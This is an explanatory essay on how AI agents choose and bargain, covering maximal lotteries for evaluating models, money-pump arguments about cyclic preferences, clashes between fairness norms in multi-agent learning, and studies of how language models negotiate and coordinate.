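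On votes held back for testing, the robust lottery did better than the ordinary one in the language group where the ordinary one did worst, but slightly worse in the groups where the ordinary one did best. The gap between win rates on the training and test votes also shrank from about 6 percentage points to 2.

The evidence that language groups disagree about particular models is weaker. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen groups preferred different models 42–47% of the time. But each of these comparisons has only 5 to 30 votes per language other than English, and the five pairs are the most extreme of 253, so chance could explain some of the disagreement.

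In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (September 2026), Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues compute a separate lottery for each context, such as a prompt. People usually compare only a few of the available agents in each context, so the paper's method, NashEval, estimates the missing margins and corrects for errors in those estimates.

They tested it on ten language models with 8,742 prompts from a benchmark called RouterBench, and on five driving agents in 256 simulated settings. The preferences came from three automated or external judges, each with consistent rankings. The main measure was exploitability, which is the average margin by which the best possible opponent would beat the method's choice. Lower is better:

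| Method | Language models | Driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| Context-dependent ratings, corrected for errors | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| Context-dependent ratings, uncorrected | 0.401 | 0.232 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |
| One robust lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

NashEval did best in both tests, but its advantage for language models was small. An opponent that knew the preferences for every prompt would still have beaten it by a margin of 0.38. Ma and colleagues state that NashEval won every head-to-head comparison, but in their results the uncorrected ratings were ahead of it by 0.014 for language models.

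### One agent with a cycle of its own

A single agent can have cyclic preferences too. If the rows of the first table are its three objectives, and it prefers whichever plan is better on most of them, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No score can represent these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

The best-known argument against such preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. It has five premises:

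1. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. Each preference is strong enough that the agent will pay 1 credit to get the plan it prefers, even if it has already paid for earlier trades.
3. The agent accepts any trade that gives it something it prefers to what it has.
4. A trader knows the agent's preferences and can make offers in any order.
5. If the agent ends up with A and fewer credits when it could have kept A for free, its preferences are at fault.

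An agent that starts with A pays 1 credit for C, then 1 for B, then 1 to get A back. It has lost 3 credits and gained nothing, and the trader can repeat the cycle. By premise 5, the agent's preferences are irrational.

Economists use the same idea to measure how inconsistent a shopper is. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) defines a money pump as what a trader could earn by selling a consumer the bundles they chose and buying back others, with no change in the trader's stock. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a consumer spends 11 on one bundle when another would have cost 8, and later spends 9 on the second bundle when the first would have cost 7. The trader could have earned 3 + 2 = 5 of the 20 spent. However, the consumer's tastes may have changed between the two purchases.

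One reply is to reject premise 3, because a sensible agent looks ahead. If it knows all three offers are coming, it can see that accepting B would lead it to buy A back. It prefers C to that outcome, so it pays 1 credit for C and stops. It has paid for a plan it prefers to A and has lost nothing.

But a trader can exploit foresight by changing the offers. The agent again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

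1. Pay 1 credit to keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

The agent reasons backwards. It would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A. Expecting that, it would accept B at the second offer, because it prefers B to C. So unless it pays now, it will end up with B, and it prefers A to B by more than 1 credit. It therefore pays 1 credit to keep A, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

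Another reply is that the agent can decide in advance to refuse every trade. This works, and it is easier for a program than for a person, because a developer can write the refusal into the code. But the agent must then turn down C even though it prefers C to A. It also keeps its first plan, so whoever assigns that plan decides the outcome, much like the person who set the order of the votes.

The refusal also casts doubt on premise 5, since the same preferences cause no loss when the agent chooses in a different way. The argument therefore doesn't prove that cyclic preferences are irrational, only that a trader who knows them can exploit an agent that acts on each one as it comes up.

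### Does the pump reach agents with gaps in their preferences?

The cluster agent with two exchange rates had no preference between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, and a discount of 0.05 on either setting didn't change that. Suppose it has 0.4 with the discount. A trader offers to swap that for 0.6, and then to swap 0.6 for 0.4 without the discount. If the agent accepts both swaps, it has lost the discount.

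This agent, by contrast, doesn't prefer what it would get in either trade. Premise 3 covers only trades for something the agent prefers, so the argument needs the stronger assumption that the agent also accepts trades when it has no preference. The agent can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. For example, after giving up 0.4 with the discount, it refuses 0.4 without the discount.

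A cyclic agent can't rely on that rule. Once a trader has offered it plans A, B and C, each is worse than another it could have had, so the rule forbids all three. Remembering past options is enough for an agent with gaps in its preferences, but a cyclic agent needs a policy that sometimes overrides what it prefers.

### What a cyclic agent can safely reveal

A trader needs to know all three comparisons to run the pump. If the agent reveals only that it prefers A to B and B to C, it looks like an ordinary agent whose favourite is A. But if the trader then offers C in exchange for A, accepting the trade signals that the agent prefers C to A, which completes the cycle. Keeping one comparison secret therefore protects the agent only if the agent also limits how often it trades.

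The agent can safely announce one final choice to a partner it may trade with again. It could draw a plan from the maximal lottery over its own three objectives, name that plan and refuse all further swaps. It can also say that it would accept the same plan with more credits. This is true of any agent that values credits, so the partner learns nothing about the cycle from hearing it.

An agent whose comparisons run in a circle can give all three to a mediator that makes a single binding decision and keeps the answers secret. A maximal lottery can use these comparisons as they are. Random dictatorship is safe against lies, but it requires a favourite, which this agent doesn't have.

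## When agents disagree about what is fair

Every rule for choosing a joint outcome assumes some view of what is fair. Agents built by different companies may follow different rules, so they can fail to agree even if each wants a fair deal. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an essay on decision theory, finds no convincing argument that even superintelligent agents would converge on one notion of fairness.

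### One game, three fair answers

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate the problem with a small game. Two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, player 1 scores 4 and player 2 scores 1. If both choose S, each scores 2. If they choose differently, both score 0. The players could also toss a coin that both can see and follow the result:

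| Outcome | Scores | Sum | Worse-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | (4, 1) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss between B and S | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Maximizing the sum of the scores gives B, maximin gives S, and maximizing the product gives the coin toss. The product rule is the Nash bargaining solution here, because both players get 0 if they fail to agree. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also the coin toss, which gives each player three-quarters of its best possible score.

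The sum and maximin rules need the players' scores to be comparable. If we multiply player 2's scores by 4, the agreed outcomes become (4, 4) and (2, 8). The sum now picks S and maximin picks B, the reverse of their earlier choices. The product rule still picks the coin toss, but it isn't neutral. Either player could call the toss unfair, because it gives player 1 less than B would and player 2 less than S would.

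Some games don't cause this trouble. If the agreed outcomes were (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss would satisfy all three rules. In other games, one player may demand an outcome that fails every rule. Between (15, 10) and (1, 11), the first is better under all three rules, and Stastny and colleagues would call a player who insisted on the second uncooperative. But this judgement also depends on the units. If player 2's scores are multiplied by 20, the outcomes become (15, 200) and (1, 220), and the second has the larger sum.

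### Agents trained on different norms

A norm, in this research, is a rule about which behaviour is acceptable and how to respond to violations. Stastny and colleagues speak of normative disagreement when developers have trained agents to maximise conflicting measures of the common good. They studied it in four environments, with learning programs that were small even then:

- the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma;
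- a repeated version of the B-or-S game;
- the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid, and each earns 1 for any coin but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour;
- an asymmetric Coin Game, in which the players must collect some coins together, although one of them gains more from these, and can collect others alone.

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game each have one obvious way to cooperate, but the B-or-S game and the asymmetric Coin Game have several. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the players maximise their total reward by always collecting coins together. A norm that also penalises inequality lets the less favoured player occasionally take a coin alone.

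The researchers used two learning methods. With LOLA, each agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns, and is given no explicit norm. With amTFT, an agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen norm and another that punishes its partner. It switches to punishment when the partner seems to stop cooperating.

Stastny and colleagues then paired agents that had trained separately. A pair scored 1 if its result was the best possible by at least one of the norms under study, and 0 if it did no better than a complete failure to cooperate. Where there was one obvious way to cooperate, most pairs did so. In the other two environments, scores fell slightly when both agents had the same norm and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents had the same problem in the B-or-S game. Some training runs settled on B and others on S, and agents from different runs often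 failed to coordinate.

### Accepting more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive agents, which accept several norms. Their version of amTFT works like this:

1. The agent has a list of norms and starts by following one of them.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different norm, the agent draws again from its list at random.
3. If its partner is really defecting, the agent punishes it.

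These are the scores in the asymmetric Coin Game:

| First agent accepts | Second accepts the sum only | Second accepts the inequality-averse norm only | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse norm only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent accepted only the sum and the second only the inequality-averse norm, the pair scored 0.12. Making the second agent flexible raised this to 0.69, and making the first flexible raised it to 0.91. These averages don't show how many pairs failed.

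With the norms the other way round, the pair scored 0.92 without any flexibility, probably because conflicting norms do damage only when each player's norm favours itself. A player that gains more from joint coins, and insists on them, treats a partner that takes solo coins as a cheat. The researchers observed agents punishing partners that were only following another norm. If the player that gains less from joint coins is the one that insists on them, there is nothing to punish.

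In the repeated B-or-S game, flexible agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no norm in common. Otherwise, they should lose little time searching. If both accept B and S and draw again after every mismatch, they have an even chance of matching each round, so they waste one round on average.

### What flexibility costs

Stastny and colleagues also argue that flexibility has a price that better engineering can't remove. Suppose player 1 follows a norm that leads to B, and player 2 follows one that leads to S. Each norm is stable, meaning that if both players follow it, neither gains by abandoning it alone. The argument then runs as follows:

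1. If both players followed player 2's norm, player 1 would score 2. Because that norm is stable, player 1 can't score more than 2 by following its own norm instead.
2. If both followed player 1's norm, player 2 would score 1. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't score more than 1 by following its own norm instead.
3. A clash therefore gives the players at most (2, 1), which is worse for both than the coin toss. It can be much worse if each mistakes the other's norm for cheating and they punish each other indefinitely.
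4. To avoid this waste, player 1 needs a policy that reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome even with a partner that won't accept B. Every such outcome gives player 2 more than 1.
5. Player 2 then does better by refusing B than by going along with it, so player 1's norm is no longer stable.

If an agent cooperates fully with partners regardless of which fairness norm they hold, it gives them a reason to insist on their own norm, even if the agents can talk. In the experiments, an agent that accepted both norms ended up following the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepted only that one. The agent can't easily tell whether such a partner is sincere, because a partner that only pretends to care about inequality can behave identically.

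### Is it safe to announce which norms one accepts?

Suppose player 1 accepts both B and S, but player 2 doesn't know this and thinks player 1 may insist on B. Player 2 can insist on S or be flexible too. If both are flexible, they settle on B or S equally often. Ignoring the rounds they lose while searching, player 2's average scores are:

| Player 2's choice | If player 1 is flexible | If player 1 insists on B |
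|---|---|---|
| Insist on S | 2 | 0 |
| Accept either | 1.5 | 1 |

Player 2 expects to score more by insisting on S if it thinks player 1 is more than two-thirds likely to be flexible. If it puts the chance at one half, it stays flexible, and player 1 scores 3 on average. If player 1 then announces that it accepts both norms, player 2 insists on S and player 1 scores only 2. The announcement leaves player 1 worse off than staying silent would have, so player 2 has exploited player 1.

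The announcement does no harm if player 2 already thought player 1 was very likely to be flexible, because player 2 would have insisted on S anyway. Silence also gives little protection in a long game, because player 2 can insist on S for a few rounds and see whether player 1 switches.

Player 1 could falsely announce that it accepts only B, and it would score 4 if a flexible player 2 believed it. But player 2 could just as easily claim to accept only S, and if both stuck to their claims, both would score 0.

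### Fixed lists and rules for choosing rules

One defence is to fix the list of norms in advance, so that a partner can't invent one that gives it everything. On the list {B, S}, a partner willing to settle on either can't push player 1 below 2. The partner can still choose whichever norm suits it best, though. Removing S would prevent that, but player 1 would then fail with any partner that insists on S.

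The agents could instead put only a compromise, such as the coin toss, on their lists. This works if both choose the same compromise. Economists have studied whether they would in work on meta-bargaining, where each agent announces a bargaining solution and a mechanism turns the announcements into an outcome. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) introduced this approach. In it, the agents' own incentives lead them to the Nash solution, which is the coin toss in the B-or-S game. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) extended the result to any number of agents and let them announce any bargaining solution.

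Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's mechanism can miss Pareto improvements, and proposed a modified version. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* finds undesirable properties in both van Damme's mechanism and a rival by Chun. A more basic difficulty is that the agents must first agree to use a mechanism. If player 2 thinks S is fair and expects the mechanism to lead to the coin toss, it has a reason to reject the mechanism too.

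### Making it costly to insist

Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a different defence in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent may accept less than it considers fair, but only if its partner also gets less than it would have under the deal the agent considers fair.

His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma over four rounds. Full cooperation gives each player 12, and full defection gives each 8. Suppose you consider (12, 12) fair, but your partner thinks the fair result is (11, 13). You should refuse (11, 13), because accepting it would reward partners for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. But you can accept (10, 11). Your partner gets 11 instead of the 12 you consider fair, so it gains nothing by disagreeing with you, and both of you still do better than the 8 you would get from full defection.

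This test needs no common unit, because it compares only the partner's own scores with each other. Yudkowsky assumes that each agent already has some idea of the fair outcome, and acknowledges that there is no canonical way to divide scores equally. He also warns that the agent must consider its partner's other opportunities. Selling a buyer half as many goods at an unfairly low price doesn't deter them if they can buy the other half elsewhere on the same terms.

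*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, turned the idea into a formal procedure. Each agent has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and the procedure picks a Pareto-optimal point from the overlap. In one example, full cooperation would give two players 1 each, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and its partner deserves 0.8. Each player caps its partner's payoff at 0.8 and lowers that cap by 0.1 for every point its own payoff falls short of 1.1. Under these caps, each player gets about 0.77. In another example, one player accepts any outcome in which it cooperates, and the procedure no longer determines how much that player gets.

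If player 1 holds out for (4, 1) in the B-or-S game and player 2 holds out for (2, 2), the same penalty of 0.1 leaves them with about (1.88, 0.79). They could reach this by sometimes choosing B together, sometimes choosing S together, and deliberately failing to coordinate the rest of the time. Player 2 would have scored 1 by accepting B, so it scores 0.21 less by insisting on (2, 2).

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested dropping the penalty and giving each player what the other considers its fair share. In the B-or-S game, this gives (2, 1), which is better for both players than the outcome with the penalty. Another commenter objected that a player's demand would then affect only its partner's score. A player could take points from its partner without losing any itself, so even slight spite would lead it to do so.

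The size of the penalty also affects whether player 2 insists in the first place. Suppose again that it doesn't know whether player 1 is flexible:

| What happens if both insist | Player 2's score | Player 2 insists if the chance that player 1 is flexible is above |
|---|---|---|
| Complete failure | 0 | 67% |
| Partial agreement with a penalty | 0.79 | 30% |
| Partial agreement without a penalty | 1 | 0% |

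Without a penalty, player 2 risks nothing by insisting. If player 1 reasons the same way, both players end up with (2, 1) instead of (3, 1.5). A gentler response to disagreement therefore makes each clash less harmful but can make clashes more common.

A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents negotiate so that nobody does worse than before, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two countries might replace a war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies when agents would choose such a change for themselves.

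Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises the main result, which is that any strategy an agent might consider has a modified version that the agent has no reason to reject. If all the agents use modified versions, each gets at least its score in the Pareto-optimal outcome it likes least, even if they disagree about what is fair. In the B-or-S game, player 1 gets at least 2 and player 2 gets at least 1, the same (2, 1) as in Armstrong's scheme.

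The result assumes that agents commit at the same time, can verify each other's commitments, and know each other's scores. It also assumes that no agent expects the others to bargain more aggressively because it has adopted the modification. The guarantee is relative to the strategies the agents started with. If they demand more because they know a safety net exists, as player 2 does in the last row of the table, they can still end up worse off than if they had stayed flexible.

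### How language models settle on a division

Current language models have habits that serve as a bargaining norm, although they do not come with a stated one. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested them on the Bargaining Table, a game without messages. Two players have squares on a 9 × 9 board with several discs, each worth points. Each player secretly assigns every disc to itself or to the other. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of its value. Any division the players agree on is an equilibrium, so each has to guess which one the other will find natural.

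The models played against choices that university students had made in an earlier study. The researchers compared them with a greedy strategy, which claims every disc, and a cooperative one, which gives each disc to the nearer player. These are the total points over ten boards:

| Player 1 | Player 1's points | Human partner's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Greedy strategy | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
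| Cooperative strategy | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

GPT-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, behaved much like the cooperative strategy and wasted fewer points than two humans did. But the greedy strategy scored more points for itself, because the students conceded many discs and the penalty for a dispute was only 20% of a disc's value. With that penalty, claiming a disc is worthwhile whenever the other player has more than a one-in-seven chance of conceding it. Two greedy players would each have lost 20.8 points.

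The models did not exploit this opportunity even when told to. The larger model, GPT-oss-120B, averaged 27.3 points when prompted to maximise its own payoff and 29.1 when prompted to cooperate. With no special instructions, it earned about as much as the smaller GPT-oss-20B, but its human partner averaged 32.0 points, compared with 18.8 for the smaller model's partner. More reasoning did not reliably improve the results. Because the partners' choices were prerecorded, the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a model that kept giving way, or how two different models would divide the discs.

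Other tests in the same study suggest that models and people can differ about which choice seems natural. Asked to pick the same prize as an unseen partner, people overwhelmingly chose "win money", while the models most often chose "win chocolate". Given a list of five years, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. Models also coordinated better within the same family than across families. A company that tests its agents only against copies of themselves could therefore miss the clashes they will have with other agents.

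Models that can talk usually reach a deal, but rarely one that is both efficient and evenly divided, according to *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which tested buying and selling agents on 160 tasks. The paper's measure of a fair deal is itself a norm. It multiplies the two sides' shares of the largest possible joint gain and requires a product of at least 0.20. An efficient deal can therefore pass with a split as uneven as 72 to 28, which many people would not call fair.

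*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared three kinds of negotiator in the same trading game. Language models made cautious offers and accepted most of those they received. People conceded out of a sense of fairness. Programs that calculated the most profitable offer from probabilities pushed hard and often refused. The total gains could look similar despite the very different behaviour. An agent that accepts most offers resembles the flexible player 1, so it will often reach a deal, but a partner that insists can easily exploit it.

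Giving a model an explicit norm may not solve this, because the model may not follow it well. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) assigned ethical frameworks to agents that negotiated how to allocate resources. An agent told to be utilitarian, maximising total benefit, scored lower on the utilitarian measure (5.17) than an agent told to give priority to the worst off (5.54). A partner that relied on an agent's stated norm could therefore be wrong about what the agent would accept, even if the agent had stated its norm honestly. Without a stated norm, something arbitrary can decide the division. In the negotiations studied by Cosentino and colleagues, opening offers shaped the final agreements more than the agents' priorities did.
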